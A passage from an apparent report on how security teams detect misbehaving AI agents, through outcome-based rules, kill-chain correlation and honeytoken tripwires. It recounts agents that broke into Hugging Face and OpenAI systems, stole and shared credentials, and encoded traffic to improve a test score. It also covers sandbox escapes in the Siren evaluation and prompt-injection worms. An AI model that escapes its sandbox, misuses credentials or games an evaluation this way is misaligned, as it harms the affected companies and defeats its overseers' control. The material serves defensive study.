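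Hugging Face's experience suggests a large difference between coverage and detection. The separate signals from its security software exposed the attack only after Hugging Face used a language model to help correlate them. Elastic likewise advises customers to have a language model combine alerts from the same machine, since an agent can set off many within minutes.

### Rules on outcomes instead of tools

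A company that runs its own agents has to decide how its detection rules should treat them, because an agent's ordinary work can trigger rules written for human intruders. The simplest remedy is to exempt the agent and every program it starts, but the exemption would still apply after an attacker had hijacked the agent. If the company instead treated everything the agent started as suspicious, its analysts would soon have more alerts than they could read.

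Elastic recommends judging the outcome of an action and giving no tool blanket trust. A security team can still silence particular noisy steps, such as repeated software installations on a machine that builds programs, but it should keep four kinds of rule active even when an approved agent is responsible. The first two cover workers and web services that start a shell, a download tool or a decoder, and the collection of credentials. The other two cover the use of those credentials, such as when someone logs in from an unusual place or begins reading stored secrets, and connections to unusual destinations by newly created programs or AI tools.

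This approach helps because an agent can easily vary its route but still has to do certain things. To reach a system it has no access to, it often needs someone's credentials, and to take data away, it has to send the data somewhere. Elastic also considers rules that detect a single outcome harder to evade than rules that require several steps in a set order.

The incidents of 2026 offer some support for this advice that doesn't depend on Elastic, because rules about outcomes worked on live agents in two cases. OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned unusual requests about accounts and permissions, which are a sign of someone using credentials. The UK's AI Security Institute discovered its misbehaving agents through connections to Tor, an unusual destination for those tests.

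Such rules tend to detect misbehaviour late, though, because the agent must achieve something before there is an outcome to detect. OpenAI's alert of 19 July came only after its agents had entered and left Hugging Face's systems. Outcomes can also be ambiguous. An agent whose job is to install software on a company's cloud servers needs the keys in the example above, so the team must either add the agent to the list of permitted tools or accept an alert each time it does its work. If the team permits the agent, the rule can no longer distinguish its proper use of the keys from misuse.

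### Signs that the intruder is an agent

While reconstructing the attack, Hugging Face's responders noticed habits that would be odd in a careful human. According to Elastic's account, agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, sometimes within seconds, perhaps because several were working in parallel or one had lost track of what it had done. Some agents followed a technically strong move with a malformed or pointless command. They also left encryption keys behind, and their searches contained words from the test they were taking.

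Investigators outside both companies found more evidence of this last habit. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which relies on public information, reports that agents searched Google for software flaws from ExploitGym's tasks and searched Hugging Face's internal Slack chat for information about their evaluation.

ATT&CK and ATLAS classify what an attacker does, so they don't capture habits in how the attacker does it, such as rerunning a command that already succeeded. Running the command twice counts as one technique, whether the intruder is a confused agent or a nervous human.

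Such habits can help an analyst investigate an alert. If they suggest an agent, she should look for other copies at work and expect the next step within seconds. A word from the agent's task may reveal its goal and perhaps who is running it. When an agent shares an employee's account on a business network, the habits could also help show which of them acted. A skilled series of commands that ends in nonsense, all within a few seconds, points towards the agent.

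Elastic rightly advises against blocking activity on these signs alone. Scheduled scripts also repeat successful commands every day, and people also mistype. In a company with hundreds of authorised agents, a rule that recognised agents would flag the harmless ones too, because the signs are evidence of who is acting, not of whether the action was allowed. A rule on task-related words needs someone to choose the words beforehand, and Hugging Face had little reason before July to watch for terms from another company's test.

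Some of the signs may also be temporary. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point to the maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data. In 2025, programmes that reward people for finding software flaws received many AI-generated reports about flaws that didn't exist. By 2026, curl was receiving more reports of real flaws than before people used AI to write them. If agents become more reliable in the same way, malformed commands will become a weaker clue.

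Some signs of misbehaviour don't depend on the agent being clumsy. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts for *Signals in the Noise* about how outsiders might detect AI systems that had escaped human control. They rate two signs as especially valuable: doing far more than a task requires, and applying great skill to a trivial goal. They rate activity at a non-human pace low because it is easy to imitate. The July attack, in which agents broke into a company to do better on a test, fits the second sign. But the study came out in June and had no confirmed incident to check its ratings against. An analyst also has to discover the goal before calling it trivial, which took a long investigation in July.

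### Can a record of human attacks cover new behaviour?

A catalogue of past attacks can only include behaviour that somebody has observed and recorded. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that AI agents will make this a serious weakness. Many detection methods depend on an attacker repeating something recognisable, such as a piece of code or a habitual order of steps, and an agent can easily vary both. They therefore expect agents' signatures to be harder to establish than those of conventional attacks and to go out of date sooner. They cite PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google described in 2025, which prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour.

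This objection is stronger against some rules than others. Rewriting a program defeats a rule that recognises the exact file, but a rule on reading the cloud keys can still apply if the new version reads them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to weaken behavioural detection as well, partly because they can use the same tools as authorised agents on the network. The concern is justified for agents in a developer's or customer's network, which have those tools from the start.

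So far, agents and the people who use them have mostly relied on known techniques. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They recorded 13,873 observations, and every one fitted an existing ATT&CK category.

That result is less decisive than it sounds, because the researchers chose accounts for which they had enough detail to map the activity onto ATT&CK, so the sample favoured activity that fitted. The study also covered only people misusing Claude, not agents that overstepped on their own. Two-thirds of the people used Claude to develop malware, which usually happens on the attacker's own computer and leaves nothing in the victim's logs. Only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement, the sort of activity a SOC would hope to catch.

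The most dangerous case in the study was a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. In 2025, it used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, and the agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Yet the group used 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as dozens of actors whom Guru and colleagues consider only a medium risk. It differed from them by letting Claude choose and carry out many of the attack's steps on its own. Guru and colleagues note that ATT&CK had no entry for that kind of autonomous orchestration, or for an AI system's decision to change course during an attack.

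On 24 November 2026, an AI agent published a fake language model on Hugging Face that contained a program for stealing credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) files the method under an existing ATT&CK technique for tampering with software that others rely on. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had made it and exposed the agent's own access key and database password. The case also shows that a catalogued technique can still go undetected, because Hugging Face gave no warning about a second fake model from the same account. The company disabled all 13 repositories in the campaign that day, and JFrog, which discovered the campaign, found no sign of real victims.

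MITRE can add new behaviour to its catalogue once someone has documented it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April release split a broad tactic, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The October release added AI-related techniques and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Mittelsteadt and colleagues date the discovery of what appears to be the same breach to February, about eight months before MITRE added it.

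A SOC can still detect the individual steps despite the missing entries. A port sweep, for example, leaves the same records whether a person or a model decided to run it. But an analyst who sees only that alert may underestimate how quickly the attack will change direction. Anthropic is developing ways to detect such autonomous decisions for its own monitoring, where it can examine how people use Claude. A company attacked by someone else's agent normally has only the traces in its own network.

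## Kill-chain analysis: detecting an intrusion by its stages

A detection rule usually checks for one action or a burst of similar ones, but an intrusion is a series of different actions. Analysts can sometimes recognise the series, even when no single step looks serious, by sorting recorded activity into stages using a model called a kill chain.

### Seven stages and one broken link

The term comes from the US military, where it describes the steps of finding and striking a target. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, applied it to computer intrusions. They worked at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and were concerned with well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal economic or military secrets. Their model has seven stages, and they suggest ways to detect the intruder at each:

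| Stage | What the intruder does | One way to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target, for instance by collecting staff email addresses | Statistics from the company's website |
| Weaponization | Hides an attack in an ordinary-looking file | Network sensors |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the target, often by email | A watchful employee |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run code when someone opens the file | A sensor on the machine |
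| Installation | Adds a backdoor, a program that keeps access open | A sensor on the machine |
| Command and control | Sends the backdoor instructions from an outside server | Network sensors |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or moves on to other machines | Audit logs |

The intruder has to complete every stage, so in this model "just one mitigation breaks the chain". An analyst can also use the stages to work out what to look for next. If she finds a backdoor contacting an outside server, somebody must have delivered and installed it, and she can work backwards to find out how. After blocking a malicious email, she can work forwards by examining the attachment to learn what it would have installed.

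Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three emails that one intruder sent to Lockheed Martin in March 2009. The first two, on 3 and 4 March, carried PDF files that exploited the same flaw in Adobe's reader. The third, on 23 March, had a new sender, new recipients and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to Microsoft. But it carried the same backdoor as the earlier emails, which contacted the same server. The intruder had also sent the second and third emails from the same network address. Lockheed Martin blocked the third attempt because of what the intruder had reused, without knowing about the new flaw.

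The argument therefore depends on intruders repeating themselves, which Hutchins and colleagues expect because new tools and servers cost money. Their case supports this for only one intruder. It is also the company's own account of failed attempts, so it doesn't show how many other intrusions succeeded unnoticed.

### Joining three weak alerts

Suppose a company's software raises these alerts about one engineer's workstation over three weeks:

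| Day | Alert | Harmless explanation | Possible stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Contacted every address on the office network | A new inventory tool | Reconnaissance inside the network |
| 11 | Downloaded 250 MB from an internal server it had never used | A new project | Collection |
| 19 | Uploaded 15 MB to an outside file server | Drawings for a supplier | Exfiltration (taking data out) |

An analyst who received these three alerts on separate days would probably close them all. If the software presented them as one case, she would see a machine that had explored the network, gathered data from somewhere new and sent data out. She would then look for a suspicious attachment or login in the days before the first alert, and compare the uploaded files with the downloaded ones.

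The three activities come from *Reframing Threat Detection* (Munson, Kichen and colleagues, 2019), but the dates and explanations are invented. A rough calculation shows why all three together are much stronger evidence than any one alert. If a company has 2,000 computers and each kind of alert affects 1 percent of them in a month, analysts receive about 60 alerts that month. If the three kinds are independent, the expected number of computers with all three is 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.002 a month, so chance alone would produce one such case in roughly forty years.

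Real alerts aren't independent, of course. An administrator's computer may scan, copy and upload every week because that is the administrator's job.

Munson and colleagues describe esINSIDER, a product from the security company eSentire that automates this kind of analysis. Every day it reads the monitored company's logs and updates a profile of what each computer has done over days or weeks. It then compares the profile with a learned model of normal behavior for that computer's role and network. It opens a case only when one or more computers look risky at several stages, and it can connect activity on related computers. The case lists the evidence so that an analyst can check it.

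The product largely ignores the break-in. Munson and colleagues argue that intruders have many ways in and usually remove the traces, but that anyone stealing data still has to find it, gather it and take it out. Lockheed Martin's model puts all three steps into its last stage. Munson and colleagues hope that concentrating on these steps will reverse the defender's usual disadvantage, because the intruder has to complete the whole campaign while the defender only has to notice enough of it. The design is sensible, but eSentire's report has no evaluation section, so it offers no evidence of how many intrusions the product catches or how many false cases it opens.

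### An intruder that starts inside

Lockheed Martin's model assumes that the intruder starts outside the network, goes through the stages in order and works largely by hand, which takes time. esINSIDER is also meant to detect insiders and allows for stages that repeat or occur out of order, but it still assumes that a campaign lasts weeks. AI agents make all of these assumptions less reliable.

A company that deploys an agent gives it an account, installs its software and connects it to internal systems. If the agent later misbehaves, the defender will find no malicious email, exploited flaw or backdoor. Even command-and-control traffic is hard to recognise, because many agents exchange messages with an outside AI provider at every step of their normal work.

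Intruders with valid access have been hard to detect with kill-chain analysis before. In 2011, Lockheed Martin discovered an intruder who was using legitimate credentials. "We almost missed it," its director of cybersecurity said in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). His team had at first thought the intruder was a new member of the department.

The July 2026 intrusion looked different on the two networks involved. At Hugging Face the agents were outsiders, and the early stages left traces. According to OpenAI, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset at 04:35 UTC on 11 July, and a Hugging Face server opened it and disclosed internal data three minutes later. At OpenAI the agents began with a credential the company had given them. The first file they are known to have written to the package server dates from 20 April, more than two months before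 they took control of the server. Nothing had to be delivered or installed for that to happen, so there would have been nothing to detect in the first five stages.

Reconnaissance inside the network is also a weaker sign of misbehaviour in agents, because an agent often starts a task knowing nothing about the network and has to look around. Munson and colleagues assume that legitimate users don't search a network this way. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 computers in the example run agents, and ordinary work gives each a 30 percent chance of raising each kind of alert in a month. Even if the alerts are independent, an average of 1.35 of these computers will raise all three each month without any misbehaviour (50 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Before agents were added to the example, chance produced that combination once in forty years.

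### Out of order and within hours

OpenAI concluded from the incident that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated operations "proceed linearly" or are limited by the attention of individual human attackers. Its timeline supports both points. By 05:04 on 11 July, the agents had stolen Hugging Face credentials and posted them on their message board. They were still exploring the configuration of Hugging Face's clusters at 15:17, and ran their first command there at 16:07, about eleven hours after the theft. The 2011 model puts theft in its last stage, but here it happened well before the agents had set up command and control. A detector that waited for the stages in sequence could have missed the theft, and one that counted how many stages had appeared, in any order, would have worked better.

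Fast intrusions are a problem for any system that processes its logs once a day. If such a system had run at midnight on that Saturday, it would have examined the first command almost eight hours late. By then the agents held a credential that gave them administrator access to several clusters; noze dates this to 22:43. A human team would probably have moved more slowly. Munson and colleagues explain how such teams work through an invented interview, in which the attacker spreads scans over days or weeks to avoid notice and pauses when colleagues are ill or busy with other targets.

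The related signals in a fast attack fall within hours of each other, so software has less history to compare and fewer coincidences to rule out. But it must finish the comparison in time to help the defender.

At OpenAI the chain developed slowly. The warning signs were spread over May, June and early July, but they all involved the same package server. An analyst who had collected everything known about that server would have had the beginnings of a case by 27 June. The agents were ingenious, but they kept returning to one machine, and Hutchins and colleagues advise defenders to exploit this kind of repetition.

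Blocking a single stage of the chain, however, did not stop the agents for long. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, but an agent got through less than two days later. Hutchins and colleagues recognize that intruders adapt, and their method relies on the defender learning from each attempt before the next. Lockheed Martin had nineteen days between the second and third emails. When many agents can try new routes in parallel, a failed attempt does little to slow them, and the defender has less time to learn from it.

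### One chain across many sessions

The July agents also divided the stages among themselves, mostly without anyone assigning roles. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, another agent extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server, and agents in separate test runs repeated the technique. That evening, an agent in another run read files of stolen results that other agents had uploaded, without connecting to the compromised machines.

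One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Its session contains a message, a login and a small read. The theft that made the login possible happened in another agent's session. A monitor that scored each session by how many stages it contained might have rated this one low, even though it was part of a large intrusion.

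The chain could continue after the agents that began it had finished. On 19 July, agents in another run, using a different unreleased model, found key material that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's package server. They used it to create new administrator credentials. Anyone examining only their run would have seen that the agents used a stolen key, but not how it had been stolen.

So the defender needs something other than the session to connect the records. esINSIDER starts from the computer, but Hugging Face reported that its attacker worked through "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", so the attacking machine is a poor way to connect them. Stolen credentials and places where agents leave files for each other are better candidates because several agents need them. If one account's key appears in ten sessions that should be unrelated, those sessions belong in one case. But a shared key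 is strong evidence of a link only if each run is given its own credential, and many of OpenAI's runs had no credential of their own for the package server.

Some of the evidence may also be in another company's network. In July, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could have reconstructed the whole chain from its own logs.

### Language-model triage at Hugging Face

Hugging Face has published only a short description of the AI-assisted triage that exposed the intrusion. Software first looks for anomalies in the company's telemetry, and a language model then separates real signals from "the daily noise". The company doesn't say how much of the correlation of those signals the model did itself.

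Correlation helped because many individual steps could pass for normal activity. According to noze, the agents moved between machines mainly by using identities instead of software flaws. They obtained valid tokens or made their own, so their connections appeared to come from accounts with permission. A worker reading a local file, an account requesting a token and a login to another cluster are all common events. They become suspicious when they involve the same worker and follow each other within hours.

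Cardiet (2026), in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, adds that the evidence was scattered. The attack moved from a worker to the underlying machine, then to cloud credentials and several clusters, and no single log source covered all of it. Language models are well suited to combining such evidence because they can compare alerts that different products word differently, without anyone having to write a rule for every possible combination. Cardiet works for Vectra AI, which sells detection products, so the emphasis on correlating evidence also suits her employer.

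She is too generous in saying that "detection worked", since nobody connected the signals from Hugging Face's security software in time. The company credits correlation with the detection, which could still be true if the correlation came late in the weekend. Hugging Face has not published the time of the decisive alert, how many real signals its model dismissed, or how many harmless ones it linked together. The case therefore shows that correlation can expose an agent's intrusion, but gives little idea of how reliably.

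The evidence is better for reconstructing an attack afterwards. Hugging Face had language-model agents analyse the full log of the attacker's actions, which took hours instead of the usual days. Part of the work was decoding the traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the attacking agents had encoded their traffic. A triage system that reads the same logs without decoding them would also miss the encoded evidence.

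Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own machines. A SOC that depends on a language model for triage should check before an incident whether the model's safeguards will block such requests.

### Redrawing the chain for prompt injection

The original stages fit badly when an attacker hijacks an agent with text instead of breaking into a computer. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposes seven stages for these attacks: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and actions on objective. "Promptware" means prompts that behave like malware.

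Several stages of the kill chain change meaning when the target is an AI model. Initial access happens when the attacker's text enters the material the model is reading. Privilege escalation means jailbreaking, or getting the model to do things it was trained or instructed to refuse. Reconnaissance moves from the start of the chain to the middle, because the attacker can use the injected text to make the model report which files and tools it has. Persistence requires only that the text stay in a mailbox, a document or the model's long-term memory, where the model will read it again.

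Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, went through five of the stages. An email carried instructions to an AI email assistant and used role-play to overcome the assistant's restrictions. The email stayed in the mailbox, where the assistant could retrieve it later. The assistant then copied the instructions into outgoing messages, which spread them to other users' assistants. It also leaked data and sent spam.

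To support the model, Brodt and colleagues sorted 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 by stage. None of the 3 from 2023 reached at least four stages, but 7 of the 12 from 2024 did, and so did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. The total is 22, although their abstract gives it as at least 21. No attack went beyond five stages. Only two achieved command and control through prompts alone, and only one study demonstrated reconnaissance.

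The trend is less dramatic than it looks. Nearly all the attacks include three stages (initial access, some form of jailbreaking and a harmful result), so malicious text sitting in a mailbox or chat channel is often enough to bring a case to four. Many of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers, who tend to publish what is new, so the longer chains may partly reflect what they chose to try. The collection shows that such chains are possible in real products, but not how common they are in attacks on companies. A later taxonomy of prompt injection, *SoK* (2026), covers the techniques of the first two stages but not reconnaissance or command and control.

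The first two stages are harder for a SOC to detect because they take place in the text the model reads. A sensor on the machine may record that the agent opened an email but not the instructions in it, so the analyst needs the transcript. Later stages are more likely to involve events that ordinary telemetry records, such as an upload or a new program. Brodt and colleagues review defences for different stages but don't test them.

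Their model also assumes that an attacker wrote the first prompt, which excludes agents that overstep on their own. In the July incident, however, messages between agents spread from one session to the next much as an injected prompt might, although no outsider had planted them. OpenAI lists these messages among the causes because they led other agents away from their assigned goals.

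## Honeytokens: decoy credentials and files as alarms

Detection rules and kill-chain analysis both have to pick harmful activity out of ordinary work that can look similar. Decoys make this easier by adding something to the network that ordinary work shouldn't touch. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, a guide for defenders, defines a honeytoken as data "whose sole purpose is to alert you when it is accessed". It can be a password, a file, a link or a key for a cloud service. Security companies often call such decoys canaries, and call a decoy computer or service a honeypot.

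### Why decoy alerts are precise against people

Suppose a company creates a cloud access key for an account with no permissions and saves it in a file on one of its servers. No employee knows about the key, and no program needs it. If someone tries to use it, the cloud service records the attempt and alerts the SOC. The company stored the key only on that server, so the analyst also learns which server the intruder took it from.

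Almost nothing harmless can set off this alarm, so she has far fewer harmless explanations to check than she had for the laptop that contacted three hundred machines. For the same reason, the alarm's precision stays high even when intrusions are rare. An alarm triggered merely by opening a decoy file is less reliable, because backup software and virus scanners open every file they find.

Defenders used decoy files before the term honeytoken existed. In the 1980s, Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, wrote fictitious files about a missile-defence project. An intruder stayed connected to read them long enough for engineers to trace the call to Germany, as Stoll recounts in *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989). The economist Gans cites a 2003 work by Spitzner for the term in *Calibrated Bait* (2026).

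Decoys catch only intruders who try to use them. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells decoys, argues that decoys work because they "exploit an attacker's objectives". Someone who wants to get into a company's cloud has a strong reason to try a cloud key. A key left in a careless place doesn't look odd, either. According to Gans, researchers in 2023 found 1,681 working credentials in public code repositories, which gave access to 723 organisations.

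The Tularosa study tested decoys on more than 130 professional red teamers, whose job is to test networks by attacking them. In a controlled network penetration exercise, the experimenters varied whether the network contained decoy systems and whether they told participants that deception was in use. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) compared how far the participants got. Decoys and the information about deception each hindered the attackers, and the combination had the greatest effect.

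So decoys can still hinder skilled people who know about them. But the study used decoy machines instead of planted credentials, and measured the attackers' progress rather than the share of alerts that were real. The claim that honeytoken alerts are precise rests mostly on the argument that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them, and that argument needs to be re-examined for AI agents.

### Catching a decoy on its way to the model

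For each step, an agent's model normally receives its context in a single request. The context is the conversation so far, including the output of the agent's last commands. If the agent opens a file that contains a decoy password, the password becomes part of the next request. Software that checks requests can find the password by comparing strings and stop the request before the model sees it.

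There is no such checkpoint for a human intruder. A sensor may record that the intruder's program opened a file, but it can't record which line the intruder noticed or stop the intruder from thinking about it.

Anthropic used a simple version of this idea after its internal exercise in February, in which a researcher tricked a colleague into running a harmful prompt. Staff discussed the working prompt on Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic then added a canary string to the thread so it would notice if anything picked up the text.

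Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (3 December 2026) describes how to use honeytokens to stop agents that leave their sandboxes or exceed their scope. The method relies on inference hooks, which let business customers inspect requests before the model processes them. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks overview*, Claude sends every prompt to a server that the customer runs, and continues only if the server answers "allow". The check also covers tool call results and the text of uploaded files. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Inference hooks*, presents the feature mainly as a way to keep confidential data from reaching the model, so honeytokens are a second use for it.

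The check happens in Anthropic's infrastructure, so it needs no software on employees' computers. It also covers Claude Cowork, so customers can inspect what the agent sends to the model even if their sensors cannot record activity inside Cowork's virtual machine.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes*, describes how the parts fit together.

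1. *Placement.* The organisation plants decoy strings where its agents should never be. These places include folders outside the files a sandbox shares with its agent, keys inside Kubernetes secrets (stored credentials), the names of servers where agents should never run, and network services outside an agent's assigned scope.
2. *Registration.* The organisation gives its hook server the list of decoys, which serve as refusal strings. The list applies only to that organisation's traffic.
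3. *Matching.* The server scans each request for the strings before the model receives it. Anthropic has released a program for this, which also checks the signature on incoming traffic and can scan hundreds of megabytes per second on each processor core.
4. *Refusal.* If a string matches, the server blocks the request and the agent gets an error instead of an answer.
5. *Alert.* The match takes place on the customer's own server, which can pass it to the SOC. If the decoy is a credential, the service it appears to unlock can raise a separate alert when someone tries to use it.
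6. *Rotation.* The organisation replaces a decoy that has become known.

Anthropic recommends random strings of at least eight characters. There are about 218 trillion (62⁸) eight-character strings of upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits, so the check should almost never match ordinary text by accident. The strings should also be short, because programs often cut off long outputs and might cut a long decoy in half.

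Step six is necessary because an attacker who learns a decoy can insert it into prompts to block the organisation's own requests, and rotating the decoy restores service. An analyst could also trigger a block by accident, since pasting an alert that quotes the decoy into Claude will return an error. A SOC that uses Claude for triage should therefore label its decoys and quote the labels in alerts instead.

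Refusing requests is harder when an agent hands part of a task to a subagent, which has its own context. If the hook blocks the subagent, the parent agent may receive only a report that something failed and look for another way to get the same information. Anthropic's program therefore includes the detected decoy in the subagent's error message by default. When the parent's next request includes that message, the hook blocks the parent too.

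### The test on recorded escapes

Anthropic tested the design on sessions from Siren, an evaluation of whether models leave a sandbox when leaving would help them finish a task. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the tasks as routine but the sandboxes as deliberately weak. According to Pogorelec, Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios across 26 sandbox environments. Each environment contains a flaw, such as a misconfiguration, a logic bug or a publicly known vulnerability. Most scenarios also contain a "tempter", something that encourages the model to leave the sandbox.

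The weak sandbox ran inside a second, hardened virtual machine without internet access, so an agent could escape the sandbox without reaching real systems. A tripwire between the two recorded any escape. The researchers then replayed the sessions to find out how often a honeytoken appeared in the model's context.

| Result | Sessions | Share of escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions replayed | 1,753 | |
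| Recorded escapes | 1,294 | 100% |
| Escapes in which a honeytoken would have blocked a request | 1,209 | 93.4% |
| Blocked only after the model had already seen the secret | 11 | 0.9% |
| Escapes without a block | 85 | 6.6% |

In the 85 misses, the agent set off the tripwire but no honeytoken reached the model. The tripwire responds to something the agent does outside its sandbox, while a honeytoken raises an alarm only if the agent brings back text that contains it. More decoys in better places could reduce such misses, but no number of decoys would catch an agent that did its harm without reading one.

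The 11 late catches occur because the hook can block only the request that contains the decoy, and anything in an earlier request has already reached the model. The block may still stop the agent from doing more, but the defender should treat the secret as exposed and replace it. If we count only the escapes that the hook would have interrupted before the model saw the secret, the figure falls slightly, to 1,198 of 1,294, or 92.6 percent.

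These are good results for such a simple check. They show that agents that leave a weak sandbox usually run into decoys placed outside it, but they are much weaker evidence of how well honeytokens would work in an ordinary company.

Siren used holes built for the test, each leading to a known place. A company doesn't know which of its sandboxes has a hole, or what an agent would find on the other side, so it has to guess where to put the decoys. Siren's scenarios also gave the agent a reason to look around outside the sandbox. An agent that gets out by accident, with nothing there to help it, may read very little.

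O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of Siren's cases, but 74 percent of the replayed sessions contained an escape. Unless the two counts are based on different definitions of an escape, the replay drew on models or scenarios that produce escapes unusually often. This doesn't invalidate the 93 percent, which concerns only the escapes, but agents that rarely escape might behave differently when they do.

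A replay also can't show how an agent responds to being blocked. The recorded agent carried on as though nothing had happened, while a live agent would have received an error and might have given up, asked for help or tried again. The measures against subagent workarounds address this problem, but only a live test can show whether they work.

Finally, the 93 percent figure is a true-positive rate. To estimate precision, a defender would also need to know how often agents run into decoys during permitted work. The 459 replayed sessions without a recorded escape are a poor substitute for such work because they also took place in sandboxes built to tempt the agent.

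### An agent that reads a decoy by accident

An employee might ask an agent to find out why a web application can't reach its database. The agent searches the application's whole directory for the database's name, as a human programmer might. The search prints passages from eleven files, including an old copy of the settings in which the security team has planted a decoy key next to the database address.

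If the company uses a hook, the agent never gets to examine the results. Its next request contains them, so the hook finds the decoy and stops the session with an error. The hook matched the decoy correctly, but the match is a false alarm as a sign of misbehaviour, because the agent was doing what the employee had asked and had shown no interest in the key.

If the company had set the alarm to go off when the key was used rather than when it was read, the agent would have read the search results, corrected the address and finished without triggering it. Whether an alarm detects reading a decoy or using it therefore affects which agents the defender catches.

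| What the agent does | Alarm on reading | Alarm on use |
|---|---|---|
| Prints the decoy in a broad search and ignores it | Goes off | Stays silent |
| Leaves its sandbox, reads a folder containing a decoy and copies real files | Goes off | Stays silent |
| Reads the decoy key and tries it because the system has refused its own | Goes off before the attempt | Goes off at the attempt |
| Tries every stored key because an employee asked which ones still work | Goes off | Goes off |

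An alarm on use gives stronger evidence, because an agent seldom logs in with a key by accident. But it comes later and misses an agent that takes real files without using the key. An agent can also use the key innocently, as the last case shows.

Defenders could mostly ignore this problem with human intruders, because a person who opens a file of passwords on a server where they have no business has usually gone looking for it. An agent reads much more widely in its ordinary work, and its searches can return hundreds of lines that are irrelevant to its task. *Honeypots for AI Agents*, a blog post about decoys for an organisation's own agents, treats behaviour as suspicious if an agent "accesses resources it was never explicitly directed to use". That criterion is too broad for the database case, because searching the old settings file was a reasonable part of the job even though the employee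 didn't mention it.

Anthropic's advice to plant decoys outside the sandbox would avoid this false alarm if the sandbox limits what the agent can read, but some sandboxes don't. The one Anthropic released for Claude Code lets the agent write only inside its workspace and blocks network access by default, but it lets the agent read files. An agent that comes across a decoy elsewhere on the machine might therefore not have broken any rule.

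Siren gives some idea of how much the rates of reading and misuse can differ. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic's latest models misused the credentials or files left within reach in 0.6 to 1.6 percent of tests, compared with 25.8 percent for the older Mythos 5. If the latest models are also the ones that reached outside their sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, they misused something in at most about 8 percent of those cases (1.6 divided by 20). For Mythos 5, the share must have been at least a quarter, because a model can misuse something outside its sandbox only in tests where it gets out, so the share among those tests can't be lower than the 25.8 percent overall.

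If a recent model reads a decoy outside its sandbox, that is therefore good evidence that the agent crossed a boundary, but weak evidence that it intends to do harm there. Whether the alert is a false alarm depends on what the SOC wants to know. A developer that wants to find every hole in its sandboxes will want all of these alerts. A customer with two analysts on duty may prefer alerts only when somebody uses a decoy.

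Operators can also reduce how often agents cross the boundary innocently. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tested several measures, including a description of the sandbox and its rules, a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox, and Claude Code's automatic approval mode. With these measures, models reached outside up to 96 percent less often. If an agent has been given the description and still reads a decoy outside the sandbox, an analyst may be able to rule out a misunderstanding more easily.

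The transcript can help an analyst judge the remaining alerts. In the database case, she could check within a minute that the command just before the block was a search for the database's name. A search for the word "password" would have given her more reason to worry.

### Traps among an agent's tools

A hijacked agent may never leave its sandbox, because the attacker's instructions tell it to misuse tools it already has. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) puts decoys among those tools. It adds three fake tools whose names describe actions no legitimate task would need, such as sending data to an attacker's server. It also plants five fake credentials and raises an alarm if one appears in a tool call. A third layer checks ordinary tool calls against a list of approved values, such as known bank accounts.

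AgentShield's fake credentials work differently from Anthropic's. AgentShield raises the alarm when an agent passes a decoy to a tool, but not when the agent only reads it, so the fix for the database error would have gone through.

Rassul and Rashid tested AgentShield on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, messaging, travel and office work. They tested four models with 176 malicious instructions in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish. In the main test, AgentShield raised an alarm in 26 to 37 percent of all attempts. Many of the other attempts failed because the model refused to follow the attacker. AgentShield caught 117 of the 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini.

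Those last figures may be unreliable because the paper's counts conflict. In a separate comparison without any defence, also with 512 runs per model, GPT-5-mini carried out no attacks. Rassul and Rashid don't explain how this fits with the 125 successful attacks in the main test. If the two tests counted success differently, the rate among successful attacks could change a lot.

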